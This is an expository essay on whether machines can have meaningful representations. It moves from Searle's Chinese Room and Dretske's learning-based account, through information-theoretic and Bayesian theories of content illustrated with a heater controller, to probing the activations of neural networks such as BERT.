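Searle imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese characters, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. The rules identify the characters only by their shapes and tell him which ones to hand out in response to which others. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call the characters he hands out answers. With good enough rules, his answers look like those of a native speaker, but he understands nothing of the story. Since he is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

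Searle held that machines can think, since he counted the brain as one that does. He also held that anything else that thinks must have causal powers equal to the brain's.

Some critics replied that the man is only one part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. Then, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* quotes Searle, there would be nothing in the system that isn't in the man, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This assumes that the man would know if anything in his head understood Chinese. The philosopher Ned Block denied that. According to *Robot Intentionality III*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, Block thought that the man could unknowingly be running a second system that understands Chinese.

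In the *robot reply*, the computer is put inside a robot to supply what it lacked in the room. It receives its symbols from a camera and sends out symbols that move the robot's arms and legs, so the character for "hamburger" would have some connection with hamburgers. Searle answered that anyone who adds this causal contact with the world has already admitted that understanding takes more than handling symbols by rules. He also argued that if he were inside the robot himself, he would see only more characters, and wouldn't know that some came from the camera and others drove the motors.

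The first point is correct, but it counts only against the view that a program is enough, which Dretske never held. The second has the same weakness as Searle's answer about memorising the rules, because it concerns what the man knows. If the camera produces a certain character only when there is a hamburger in front of it, that character carries information about hamburgers even if the man is unaware of it. It remains unclear whether the character means anything to the robot.

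### Why Dretske denied that computers add

Dretske accepted Searle's conclusion about the computers of the time. In *Machines and the Mental* (Dretske, 1985), he wrote that even the most sophisticated of them lacked something essential to being a rational agent. He argued that a computer has no access to what its symbols mean. Their meaning depends on our purposes, so it is irrelevant to what the machine itself is doing. He did not object that computers lack feelings. We don't deny that someone can love because they can't do calculus, he pointed out, so we shouldn't deny that a computer solves problems because it never suffers indigestion.

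Suppose a logic gate's output voltage is high when both of its input voltages are high, and low otherwise. The gate computes "and" if we let high stand for "true", but it computes "or" if we let low stand for "true", because its output is low whenever at least one input is low. Nothing in the gate determines which reading is correct. Dretske thought that the same is true of a computer's arithmetic, and that strictly speaking we do the adding and use the computer as a tool.

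Computers carry information in Dretske's sense. A calculator's state can guarantee that someone has pressed the 7 key, but that is information about the key, not about the number 7. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (Dretske, 1986), he held that symbols are truly numerical information only if they matter to the thing that manipulates them.

In 1985 he thought that a machine would need symbols whose connection with the world gave them a meaning independent of us. He required that "some of its symbols be actual signs of the conditions they signify". A person's word "dog" is connected with dogs because the sight and sound of dogs can produce it, but a line of computer code stating that all dogs are animals has no such connection.

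The philosopher Larry Hauser preferred Dretske's argument to Searle's. In *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport, 2005), which he first presented in 1991, he complained that Searle's claim that symbols mean nothing *to the computer* is hard to distinguish from the claim that the computer isn't conscious. Dretske at least named an observable difference. But Hauser thought Dretske's test excluded too much. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, wrote books full of words for things she had never seen or heard, and she presumably meant something by them.

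The test may also exclude too little. Nobody can see or hear a number, so the most we could require of someone who means two by "2" is that they can count two things. A calculator can count key presses, so if counting is enough, its numerals mean numbers to it after all.

Contrary to Dretske, Dietrich argued in *Computationalism* (1990) that if thinking is computing, then computers have intentionality just as people do. He did distinguish machines that multiply from machines that only give the right products. In his view, a machine that works out 4 × 7 by adding four sevens multiplies, but one that finds 28 in a stored table only looks up the answer. Dietrich accepted that this distinction depends partly on which explanations theorists find satisfactory, whereas Dretske wanted one that didn't depend on theorists.

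### How meaning can explain behaviour

Dretske gave his fullest answer in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He started from an objection to the idea that meaning has any effect, which he later illustrated with a vending machine. *Robot Intentionality IV*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, explains that a coin has a size, a weight and a value, but only the size and weight affect the machine. A worthless disc with the same size and weight will also get you a drink. Similarly, if a belief is a brain state, its physical properties move the body, and what it is about seems to make no difference.

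To answer this, Dretske distinguished two kinds of cause. A *triggering cause* makes something happen now, as a coin makes a vending machine release a can. A *structuring cause* explains why the trigger has that effect. The coin's value matters as a structuring cause, since manufacturers built machines to respond to discs of that size and weight only because such discs were money. Dretske argued that what a state indicates can be a structuring cause in the same way, and that this happens when an animal learns.

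*Making a Thinking Robot* (Grundy 1991), an undergraduate thesis that Dretske supervised at Stanford, sums up the theory in two conditions. To represent anything, a system must have internal signs that indicate conditions in the world. It must also have learned, in the sense that these signs came to control its movements *because of what they indicate*. The second condition rules out the calculator. Its counter may indicate the number of key presses, but it controls the display because engineers connected it that way.

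Dretske's account also rules out inherited fears. Grundy imagines Jed, who has a severe fear of heights but grew up in flat Iowa and has never been high enough to notice it. When he visits a skyscraper in Chicago, his knees will shake because falls killed some of his ancestors' rivals, and nothing in his own life explains why heights make him shake. On this account, the shaking is a reflex and doesn't come from anything Jed believes or wants.

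Dretske defended this way of working in *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works* (Dretske, 2000), an essay from 1994. He wrote that to understand thought, we need a recipe for making it out of parts that do not already think. Just as a recipe for candy can't have candy as an ingredient, a recipe for thought can't include anyone's interpretations, even an onlooker's. By this standard, McCarthy's and Dennett's ways of ascribing beliefs can't serve as theories of what a belief is.

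Dretske thought that original intentionality was common, and that even an ordinary compass has it. Nobody has to interpret the needle for it to indicate north. But the needle can't be wrong in the way a belief can, and what it indicates makes no difference to the compass. He proposed that learning could supply both missing features.

### A heater controller that learns

A heater controller from the factory has a wire from its register r to the heater. Now imagine a second controller with two registers. One is r, with its usual 98% accuracy. The other, s, is 1 when the hall light is on, which has nothing to do with the temperature. At first either register may control the heater. Each morning the tenant presses a button if the heater did the right thing overnight, and the machine counts this as a reward of 1. Otherwise the reward is 0. The machine keeps an estimate V of how well each register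 does, starting from 0.5, and after each night it updates the estimate for the register it used:

new V = V + 0.1 × (reward − V).

After r has controlled the heater for n nights, its estimate will on average be 0.98 − 0.48 × 0.9ⁿ, or about 0.92 after 20 nights. The estimate for s stays near 0.5. The machine usually gives control to the register with the higher estimate, so r soon controls the heater nearly all the time.

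The two controllers now behave alike, and in both of them r = 1 is the triggering cause of the heating, but the structuring causes differ. In the factory model, r controls the heater because an engineer knew that r goes with cold, while in the second controller it does so because r actually goes with cold. The tenant knows nothing about registers, and the engineer who designed the learning rule didn't need to know which register would come to control the heater. On Dretske's account, the second controller therefore has at least a very simple belief that the room is cold, and the factory model has none.

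This kind of learning also helps with the disjunction problem. When r = 1 in a warm room because of a fault, the machine gets no reward and V falls. So r gained control in spite of its faults, which gives us reason to say that r = 1 means "cold" and not "cold or fault". But the tenant may press the button only on comfortable mornings. What r indicates about the tenant's comfort would then explain its promotion just as well as what it indicates about the room, and the theory doesn't determine which of the two r = 1 means.

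Dretske's strict notion of indicating causes the same problem for learning as it did for natural selection. The learning rule promotes r, despite its errors, because r = 1 makes cold much more probable, not because it guarantees cold.

Grundy wanted to know what it would take to build a robot that meets Dretske's conditions. He had worked on Flakey, a robot at SRI International with a ring of twelve sonar sensors. At a family day it said to children, "I am six years old. How old are you?" The children answered and tried to keep talking to it, but Grundy, who had written many of its routines, was unimpressed.

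The robot Flakey followed walls by turning towards a wall when it got too far away and turning away when it got too close. Grundy had set the distances by hand. He could have let Flakey set them itself by counting how often it hit the wall or lost it, but he didn't think this would be learning in Dretske's sense, because Flakey would change only the numbers in its procedure. He suggested that Flakey might instead rewrite its own program or use an artificial neural network.

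This is a poor place to draw the line, since a neural network also learns by changing numbers. A better test, from Dretske's own definition, is whether a sign gains control over movement because of what it indicates. The second heater controller passes this test, although only two numbers in it change. Flakey's sonar does not, because Grundy had already put it in control of the wheels.

### Dennett's reply that human meanings are derived too

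Dennett rejected the distinction between original and derived intentionality. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), he began with the coin detector in an American drinks machine, which enters a state Q when someone inserts a quarter. Q means "US quarter" only because that is what the owners want the device to detect. Dennett then imagined the machine being shipped to Panama, where for years the quarter-balboa was a coin of the same metal, size and weight. If the local Pepsi franchise chose the machine because it accepts these coins, then Q now means "quarter-balboa" and accepting a US quarter is a mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

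Searle, Fodor and Dretske could all agree about the drinks machine. Dennett went further and claimed that people are no different, using a story about a robot. In his story, you want to see the 25th century, so you arrange to sleep in a capsule until 2401 and build a robot to carry it about. The robot must find energy, avoid danger, make its own plans and bargain with rival robots. It may take up projects that you would have hated. If artefacts have only derived intentionality, then so does this robot, however clever it is. The biologist Richard Dawkins had described living bodies as survival machines that natural selection built to preserve genes. By the same reasoning, our intentionality derives from our genes.

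The obvious difficulty is that genes don't mean anything. Dennett saw this, and answered that natural selection can favour a design for a reason that nothing represents. That may explain how functions can exist without a designer, but a shopping list gets its meaning from people who already have meanings, and natural selection has none. So the argument doesn't show that human meaning is derived in the original sense of the word. But it removes one reason for denying that robots have meanings of their own, because it shows that something can exist to serve another's ends and still have them, as people do.

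Dennett also concluded that meanings are not always definite. Suppose a tribe uses the word "glug" for an invisible, explosive gas in its marshes. All the gas there has been methane, but the tribe knows no chemistry. If we show them acetylene and they call it "glug", are they wrong? Dennett thought that nothing about the tribe settles this, and that there is no deeper fact to discover. Dretske wanted each belief to have one definite content. The learning controller supports Dennett's view, since its history doesn't settle whether r = 1 is about the room or the tenant.

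Dretske and Dennett also disagreed about whether a state must get its original meaning from learning. Dretske told Dennett in a letter that an artefact could acquire original intentionality but couldn't have it when it was created, and that the robot with the capsule would probably acquire some during its first years. Dennett replied that if trial and error can give a state its meaning within one lifetime, natural selection can do so over many lifetimes. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest for a reason it has no idea of. Dennett saw a gradual scale from the cuckoo to a murderer who knows what he is doing and why. On his view, the factory-wired controller is at the bottom of the same scale.

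### Copies without a history

Swampman is as much a problem for theories that rely on learning as for those that rely on natural selection. Davidson did not think that Swampman, his accidental double, had any thoughts. He wrote that it couldn't recognise his friends because it had never known them. In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan (1996) quotes this beside a passage from her 1984 book, where she had already reached the same conclusion.

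Grundy shows how strange this is by imagining a double of himself. If asked whether he went to kindergarten, the double will say yes, although on Dretske's theory he has no belief about it. But the double can learn, so he might hear his own answer and come to believe, falsely, that he went.

Dretske used a car to weaken the intuition that such doubles have beliefs. In 1996 he argued that if a whirlwind assembled an exact duplicate of his Toyota, its dashboard needle would have no function, so it couldn't represent how much petrol was in the tank. Some people will share this intuition about the needle and still think Swampman has beliefs.

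Millikan gave a more general defence, that sciences study groups whose members resemble each other for a reason. Real people have similar minds because they share an evolutionary history, while Swampman resembles them by accident, so he can't show us what representation is. *What really lives in the swamp?*, a paper forthcoming in *Philosophy of Science*, accepts this but uses Swampman differently. Researchers sometimes remove part of an animal's brain, and if the animal can still do a task, they conclude that the task didn't need that part. In the same way, we can imagine away a person's history and conclude that the explanations in cognitive science don't depend on it if they still work.

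That test is better than intuition, and its result depends on what we want to explain. The present wiring and the reading r = 1 are enough to explain why the heater came on tonight, and the same explanation works for a copy without a past. But if we want to explain why r controls the heater and s doesn't, there is either no explanation for the copy or a different one. Dretske meant beliefs to explain facts of this second kind.

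For machines the problem is practical, because people copy them all the time. Grundy pointed out that if Flakey ever did learn to represent things, its makers wouldn't train a thousand more robots from scratch. They would copy the trained one. He compared four versions of Flakey, and the same four are possible for the heater controller:

| Controller | Why r = 1 runs the heater | Belief about the room, according to Grundy |
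|---|---|---|
| Trained | r went with cold during its own training | Yes |
| Accidental | No reason, since its parts came together by chance | No |
| Copied | A technician copied the trained controller | No |
| Factory-wired | An engineer knew that r goes with cold | No |

Grundy found the copied machine the hardest case. If representing is a kind of function, the copy should have that function, because someone who deliberately copies a spoon makes another spoon. But he feared that if a technician could pass on meaning by copying a machine, an engineer could also build meaning in directly. The factory-wired machine would then have beliefs, contrary to Searle's argument. So Grundy denied that the copy had beliefs.

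The two cases differ more than he thought. The engineer has to know what r indicates to connect it to the heater, but the technician can copy the settings without knowing anything about r. In the copy, r still controls the heater because r was correlated with cold in the original machine. That history is enough on a theory like Millikan's, which lets a part inherit its function from the earlier parts it copies. Dretske's theory requires the history to belong to the individual, and it is not obvious what counts as an individual when the thing that learned is a list of numbers. If a technician moves the trained settings to a new circuit board and throws the old one away, it would be odd to say that the controller has lost its belief.

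Grundy accepted that a copied robot could begin to represent things once it started learning for itself. Suppose the copied controller starts with V = 0.97 for r. On the first cold night, it turns on the heater without believing anything. After 20 nights of rewards, its own experience helps explain why r is still in control, so it presumably has a belief by then, although V has risen only to about 0.979 on average.

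## Content from probabilities and from physical processes, since 1986

In 1983 Dretske wrote that he knew only one reason not to require a probability of 1, which was the worry that few or no signals ever reach it. Noisy sensors make that worry reasonable, and learning and natural selection can both favour a register that is right only 98% of the time. Many theorists have therefore tried to explain content in terms of changes in probability. They have to accept that information fades along a chain of copies, but they may be able to explain how a state that carries information can be false.

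### Sayre and the problem of averages

Kenneth Sayre (1986), in *Intentionality and information processing*, used Shannon's theory more directly than Dretske had. He argued that a visual representation is a pattern of activity in the cortex that constantly adjusts to the object in view. The adjustments keep the mutual information between pattern and object high enough for the animal to keep controlling its behavior. When someone runs to catch a ball, the pattern must keep changing as the ball moves. Sayre thought that Shannon information becomes meaningful when a pattern locks on to an object in this way. Animals need such patterns because they are highly ordered systems that fall apart unless they keep finding energy.

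Dretske had explained three years earlier why averages can't supply content. Suppose one message says that his grandmother has had a stroke and another that his daughter is getting married. We can average the amounts of information in the two messages, but not their contents. Mutual information is an average amount of information, so we can't use it to determine what a pattern in the cortex means on a particular occasion.

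Sayre's theory survives part of this objection. Mutual information relates two particular variables, so it can help determine what a state is about. The heater controller's register r shares 0.86 bits with the room's temperature and none with the hall light, which is a reason to say r is about the temperature. But the mutual information would be the same if the wiring were reversed, so it doesn't determine whether r = 1 means cold or warm.

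Adams also objected, mainly to Sayre's 1976 book, that Sayre never explained how a representation can be false. If the mutual information drops, the animal has lost track of the object, which is different from representing it wrongly.

### From averages to single states

The obvious repair is to look at the numbers that go into the average. For one value of the register and one condition s of the room, the number is

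log₂ [P(s given r) / P(s)].

The log ratio is positive if the reading makes the condition more probable and negative if the reading makes it less probable. When r = 1, it is log₂(0.98 / 0.5) ≈ +0.97 bits for a cold room and log₂(0.02 / 0.5) ≈ −4.64 bits for a warm one. Weighting these values by 0.98 and 0.02 gives an average of 0.86 bits again. Reversing the wiring swaps the two values but leaves the average unchanged, so only the separate values show which condition the reading makes more probable.

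In *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), the psychologist Marius Usher used such numbers to choose a single content for each state. He proposed that a state represents the kind of thing for which the number is highest. By Bayes's rule,

P(s given r) / P(s) = P(r given s) / P(r),

and P(r) is the same for every candidate. So the theory selects the source that best predicts the state. Cold rooms produce r = 1 in 98% of cases and warm rooms in 2%, so r = 1 means that the room is cold.

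This content can be false because it doesn't depend on what caused the reading on a given night. It also doesn't depend on how common cold rooms are. In the house that is cold only 2% of the time, the numbers are +4.64 for cold and −0.97 for warm, so r = 1 still means cold. Usher gets this result without considering the machine's history or purpose.

The result depends on which candidates we compare. If we add "the room is cold or the sensor is wrong", the probability of r = 1 given that candidate is 0.50 / 0.51, or about 0.9804. This is slightly higher than the 0.98 for "the room is cold", so the disjunction problem returns. For "the room is warm and the sensor is wrong", the probability is 1. We can exclude these candidates for the controller by allowing only "cold" and "warm", but nobody supplies such a list for an animal. The thought "dog" doesn't mean "large dog in good light", even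 though large dogs in good light probably cause it more reliably than dogs in general do.

In *Signals* (2010), the philosopher Brian Skyrms took the content of a signal to be the whole list of its effects on the probabilities of the possible conditions, rather than choosing one candidate. The content of r = 1 is the pair (+0.97, −4.64). An ordinary proposition is a special case. A signal excludes any condition whose entry in the list is −∞, and its propositional content is that one of the others holds. If the sensor never made errors, for example, r = 1 would reduce the probability of a warm room to zero, and its content would be (+1, −∞).

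When r = 1 in a warm room, the reading lowers the probability of the room's actual condition. Skyrms counted this as misinformation, and as deception if it systematically benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. But a misleading signal can have content that isn't false. The pair (+0.97, −4.64) leaves a 2% chance that the room is warm, and that chance is still correct on a night when the room is warm, just as a forecast of a 2% chance of rain isn't made false by rain.

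When a signal does exclude conditions, its propositional content can't be false either, because a condition gets −∞ only if the signal never occurs in it. The philosopher Jonathan Birch pointed this out in 2014 and proposed that a signal's content is the information it would carry if its sender and receivers evolved to the nearest stable arrangement in which every condition has its own signal. For the controller, that arrangement presumably has r = 1 only in cold rooms, so r = 1 means cold and can be false. But a controller doesn't evolve unless someone trains or selects it, so for most machines nothing determines which improved version should count.

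### Information that a system needs to survive

A rock's temperature carries information about the weather, but the rock doesn't use it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, tried to separate such correlations from meaningful ones by defining *semantic information* as the part of a system's correlation with its surroundings that the system needs to continue existing. They wanted a definition that applies to any physical system, whatever its origin, so they avoided relying on natural selection or on goals assigned by a scientist.

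One way to find out what information a system needs is to scramble the correlation between the system and its surroundings. Some birds hide food and remember where it is. If we moved these birds at random between forests, their memories would no longer match where food is hidden, and more of them would die within a year. If we moved rocks between fields, they would last just as long as before. A hurricane exists only as long as energy flows from a warm ocean to cold air, but if we moved it to another stretch of warm ocean, it would be about as strong an hour later, so it too has little use for information about its surroundings.

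Kolchinsky and Wolpert define the value of a system's information about its surroundings by comparing two starting distributions. The first is the joint probability distribution p(x, y) over the states of the system and its surroundings. The second is p(x) × p(y), which keeps the separate probabilities for the system and the surroundings but removes the correlation between them. They let the system run from each distribution for a chosen time, and the value of the information is the resulting difference in the system's *viability*, a measure of the extent to which it still exists.

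Their main measure of viability is the negative of the system's entropy. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of a bacterium's atoms produce a living bacterium, so one whose state is very uncertain is unlikely to be alive.

Scrambling the whole correlation doesn't show which part of it mattered. A system might have 1 useful bit about where food is and 1,000 bits that don't affect its viability. So Kolchinsky and Wolpert also consider partial scrambling, in which the system can no longer distinguish certain states of its surroundings. They look for the scrambling that leaves the least mutual information while keeping viability the same. The mutual information that remains is the amount of semantic information. The content of a system's state is the probability distribution over the surroundings, given that state, after this scrambling.

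They tested the definitions on a simulated agent that looks for food. The food is equally likely to be in any of five places in a row, and the agent starts in the middle, knowing exactly where the food is. It moves towards the food and can eat it from one place away. If it goes too long without eating, it enters a "death" condition of very high entropy.

The agent begins with log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, of information about where the food is. It can eat at once if the food is in any of the middle three places, so it doesn't need to distinguish them. Merging them leaves about 1.37 bits, which is the semantic information. A memory that records the food as being in place 2 therefore has the content that the food is in place 2, 3 or 4, each equally likely. This seems to confuse what the memory represents with how much of that information the agent needs. If the food is in place 4, the memory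 is wrong, although the mistake is harmless.

Scrambling all the information lowers the agent's viability after five steps by about 22.1 bits. Acquiring a bit physically requires a minimum amount of work, which the agent could instead have used to lower its own entropy by a bit. The information adds about 9.5 times as much viability as the agent would have gained by using that minimum work to lower its entropy directly.

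The same method can distinguish the heater controller from one with reversed wiring. Suppose the system consists of the controller and the water pipes, which burst if the room is cold and the heater stays off all night. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also allow viability to be defined as the probability that a system is in a state where it can keep going, which here means the pipes are intact.

| Wiring | Chance that the pipes survive | Chance after scrambling | Value of the information |
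|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99% | 75% | +24 points |
| Reversed | 51% | 75% | −24 points |

Both controllers have 0.86 bits of semantic information because the correlation affects the pipes in both cases, though it helps one controller and harms the other. But a harmful correlation is not the same as false content. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention a bacterium that has accurate information about where food is but uses it badly, by swimming away from the food.

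If we count only the controller as the system, and cold doesn't damage it, scrambling does no harm and the register has no semantic information. The same is true if we look only one second ahead. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that their measures depend on where we draw the boundary of the system, how far ahead we look and which probabilities we start from. They suggest choosing these to maximise the semantic information.

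They also admit that the scientist chooses the measure of viability. They defend their choice on the grounds that it applies to everything from rocks to galaxies, and that a system must nearly always keep existing to achieve any other goal. But low entropy is a poor test of whether something still exists. A human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a person who turned into a rhinoceros might lose no viability by this measure.

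The controller senses the room repeatedly, so the information it starts with matters less than the information it keeps taking in. For such cases Kolchinsky and Wolpert use *transfer entropy*, the amount by which knowing the present state of the surroundings reduces uncertainty about the system's next state when the system's present state is already known. They scramble this flow of information without changing the initial correlation between the system and its surroundings.

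In 2023 Damian Sowinski and colleagues applied this version to a simulated forager that finds food with a sensor. They added noise to the sensor and measured the forager's expected lifetime. Up to a threshold the noise made almost no difference, but beyond it the forager died much sooner. The forager therefore needed only part of the information its sensor supplied.

### Reading a machine's states as probabilities

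In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) defined an interpretation of a machine in terms of how its states change, without referring to its actual surroundings. Their *interpretation map* assigns each state y a probability distribution b_y(h) over hidden conditions h, such as cold and warm. The interpretation also includes a model, which gives the probability of each input s under each condition.

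The map counts as an interpretation only if the states change as Bayesian updating requires. In the simplest case, the hidden condition doesn't change. Then, whenever input s can take the machine from state y to state y′,

b_y(h) × P(s given h) = P_y(s) × b_y′(h),

where P_y(s) is how probable the machine in state y takes the input s to be. Dividing both sides by P_y(s) gives Bayes's rule. The new state must stand for the belief that results from conditioning the old one on the input.

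One example from Virgo and colleagues is a machine that only counts how many more inputs of one kind than of another it has received. A heater controller can work this way. It takes repeated readings of a room whose temperature doesn't change, adds 1 to a number k when the sensor signals cold, and subtracts 1 when it signals warm. In a model where the sensor is right 98% of the time, each reading multiplies or divides the odds of cold by 49, so the probability of cold is 49ᵏ / (1 + 49ᵏ). Virgo and colleagues used a model in which each input is right 75% of the time, which gives 3ᵏ / (1 + 3ᵏ). In a third model, the sensor is wrong 98% of the time.

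| k | Sensor right 98% of the time | Sensor right 75% of the time | Sensor wrong 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.9996 | 0.9 | 0.0004 |

All three columns satisfy the equation, so the same machine has at least three interpretations, including the reversed one that has been a problem since McCarthy. We cannot tell from the machine's workings which is correct.

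The ordinary one-bit controller can't have the beliefs in the left-hand column if the room never changes, because a second reading of 1 should raise the probability of cold and the register can't record that increase. It can have a belief of 0.98 if the model treats the room's temperature as a new coin toss before every reading, but that assumption is false in a real house.

This resembles the rule by which Rosenschein's machines updated a stored value, with probabilities in place of sets:

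| | Situated automata | Bayesian interpretations |
|---|---|---|
| What a state stands for | A set of possible moments | A probability distribution |
| What an input does | The machine intersects two sets | The machine conditions on the input |
| How time passes | The set moves forward one step | The probabilities move forward one step |
| What the machine may forget | Anything | Only what makes no difference to its beliefs under the model |
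| Whether the model must fit the world | Yes, or the stored values may be false | No |

The bottom row shows the most important difference. For Rosenschein, an error meant that the designer had permitted the wrong histories. Virgo and colleagues wanted to allow beliefs that are consistent but wrong. A machine can be unlucky with its readings, or it can have a mistaken model, which might treat inputs as independent when each one depends on the last.

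The drawback is that a machine can have such beliefs without any connection to what they are about. If we disconnect the sensor and feed the counting controller random signals, every column of the table is still a consistent interpretation. Fodor had asked for a theory that connects beliefs with the world and lets them be false. Kolchinsky and Wolpert account for the connection, and Virgo and colleagues for the possibility of error. Researchers who look for belief states in trained neural networks try to account for both by training a network on data from a known source and comparing its states with the beliefs a Bayesian would have about that source.

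### Rocks and noisy registers

Even a rock has an interpretation of this kind. Suppose nothing changes the rock's state, and we interpret it as 70% confident that it will rain next Thursday. If, in our model, none of the rock's inputs is evidence about the rain, Bayes's rule requires the rock to stay 70% confident, which it does. Virgo and colleagues note that every machine also has an interpretation with an empty model, in which there is nothing to have beliefs about.

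Another loophole comes from inputs that the machine supposedly considers impossible. Bayes's rule doesn't define what to believe after an event with probability zero, so the definition allows any belief. A machine that is certain that the room is cold and that the sensor is never wrong may change to any belief when the sensor signals warm. Virgo and colleagues suggest several ways to tighten the definition, such as leaving some states without an interpretation or forbidding such inputs, but don't choose among them.

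The definition is already very strict in one respect. The belief after an input has to be the same whichever state the machine ends up in, so if every input can take a machine from any state to any other, all its states must stand for the same belief. Such a machine has only trivial interpretations, however improbable most of the changes are.

The interpretation therefore depends heavily on where we draw the boundary of the heater controller. If the machine's input is the sensor's signal, the register always copies it, and we can interpret r = 1 as a belief of 0.98 that the room is cold. If the sensor is part of the machine and the input is the actual temperature, any temperature can lead to either value of r, so r = 1 and r = 0 must stand for the same belief. Even with the sensor outside the machine, if heat could flip the register once in a billion years, the register would have only trivial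 interpretations. The theory thus requires certainty, as Dretske's did, but within the machine. Virgo and colleagues expect approximate versions of Bayes's rule to have similar equations, which might tolerate some noise.

### Adding goals

We might exclude the rock by considering what a system does, since nobody would say that the rock acts on a belief about the rain. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) extends the method to partially observable Markov decision processes, the problems for which researchers developed belief states. A system counts as an agent if we can interpret its states as beliefs that update correctly and its actions as the best ones given those beliefs and a goal. The paper uses this consistency check in place of Dennett's test, which justified the intentional stance by its success in prediction.

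McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ascribe beliefs and goals to a system using only its inputs and outputs. They combine a belief and a goal into one imaginary environment, which can be quite different from the real one. "Success" may occur at any step in this imaginary environment. We may ascribe both the belief and the goal to a system if no other behaviour would be more likely to succeed there at least once.

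These ascribed beliefs do not always change as an ordinary Bayesian's would. Suppose a robot has to press a hidden button, which is at A with probability 0.6 and at B with probability 0.4, and it gets no sign of whether a press has worked. Its best plan is to press at A and then at B. After the first press, an ordinary Bayesian would still put the button at A with probability 0.6. McGregor and colleagues' rule also conditions on the robot not having succeeded yet, even though it may have. The ascribed belief is then that the button is certainly at B, which fits the robot's next move. The rule works because the robot needs to succeed only once, so its later actions don't matter if it has already succeeded. McGregor and colleagues call this *value-laden filtering* because the ascribed belief depends partly on the goal.

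Requiring a system to have a goal doesn't exclude the rock either. McGregor and colleagues proved that every system has an interpretation of this kind, though it may be trivial. For example, if a goal is met whatever a system does, all behaviour is equally good and we can ascribe that goal to anything.

A stricter test requires that the system's behaviour be the *only* best one for some belief and goal. Provably, the systems that pass are exactly the deterministic ones. A system that chooses at random between two actions, for example by tossing a coin, fails because its behaviour can be best only if both actions are equally good, and then always choosing one of them would do just as well. A rock that always stays where it is passes. The heater controller passes if its input is the sensor's signal, but fails if the sensor is counted as part of the controller, because its response to a cold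 room is then partly random.

The result changes if we compare a system only with others that have the same limits. Suppose a driver has to take the later of two identical exits and can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns off, he takes the wrong exit, and if he never does, he misses both. Turning off with a probability of one half at each exit gives him a 1 in 4 chance of taking the right one, which is the best a driver without memory can do. So random behaviour can be uniquely best for a system with a poor memory. But limits on memory can also stop a system's ascribed beliefs from updating by the value-laden rule.

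McGregor and colleagues don't regard the number of possible interpretations as a defect. They agree with Dennett that taking the intentional stance is a choice, and add that how to take it is also a choice. They also think a theory should explain in what sense a thermostat behaves like an agent, even if it isn't really one. The mathematical companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), questions whether optimal behaviour for some task can, in principle, distinguish agents from non-agents. Earlier researchers had designed algorithms to make this distinction, but had assumed that the two classes were well defined.

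Settling on a single answer requires a reason to prefer one consistent interpretation to another. Virgo and colleagues found a possible reason in the free energy principle, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, which describes persisting systems as if they were inferring the causes of what they sense. The theory bases its models on the system's real surroundings, so perhaps the best interpretation is the one whose model fits those surroundings most closely. For the counting controller, this would select the left-hand column of the table and exclude the reversed one.

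But if we moved that controller to the house where the room is cold only 2% of the time, its belief at k = 0 would fall from 0.5 to 0.02, although nothing inside it had changed. A rule that always chose the best-fitting model would also make it very hard for a machine to have a mistaken model. Virgo and colleagues mention in a footnote that a designer's intention or natural selection might decide between interpretations instead. Either could give a machine a mistaken model, but the model's content would then depend on the history or the outside purpose that Kolchinsky and Wolpert had tried to do without.

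## Measuring what neural networks carry, since 2020

The builders of the heater controller decided what its register would stand for, but nobody decides what the numbers inside a neural network stand for. The network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which uses adjustable *weights* to turn one list of numbers into another. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs are good. Researchers must then find out what the numbers in each layer, called its *activations*, carry information about.

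### Reading activations with a probe

The usual method is to train a *probe*, a much smaller model that reads a chosen fact off the activations. An example in Yetman's *Representation in large language models* (2025) is a translation network whose input may be English or French. To find out whether its first layer carries information about the language, researchers would follow the procedure that Belinkov (2021) reviews in *Probing Classifiers*:

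1. Run the network on many sentences without changing its weights, and record the layer's activations for each.
2. Label each set of activations with the language of the sentence.
3. Train the probe on some of these pairs. Its only input is the activations, and training adjusts its weights to reduce its errors.
4. Test it on the remaining pairs.

If the probe does well on the new cases, the layer carries information about the language. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects this method with Dretske's theory. If a probe can almost always predict from the activations whether a picture shows a cat, the activations probably represent the cat.

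*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) explains that a probe also gives a minimum for the mutual information between the activations and the fact. Suppose a probe reads the heater controller's register r and gives a probability of 0.98 to whichever condition r indicates. It leaves 0.14 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the room, so the register must carry at least 0.86 bits. A cruder probe that gives a probability of 0.9 leaves 0.22 bits, so it shows only that the register carries at least 0.78. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers measuring how much information is present should use the best probe they can build, however complicated.

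### Why a successful probe proves little

The same reasoning led Pimentel and colleagues to doubt whether probing was worthwhile at all. Processing can't add information, so nothing a network computes from a sentence can contain more information about its grammar than the sentence itself. The network may not lose any information either. The language model BERT almost certainly produces a different list of numbers for every word in every sentence, so someone could in principle recover the text from the numbers. BERT's activations would then carry exactly as much information about grammar as the text, and a powerful enough probe could extract all of it.

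In their experiments, they also found that BERT's activations had little advantage over a control that contained only the identity of each word. BERT gave a higher estimate of the information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages, because most words are the same part of speech wherever they occur.

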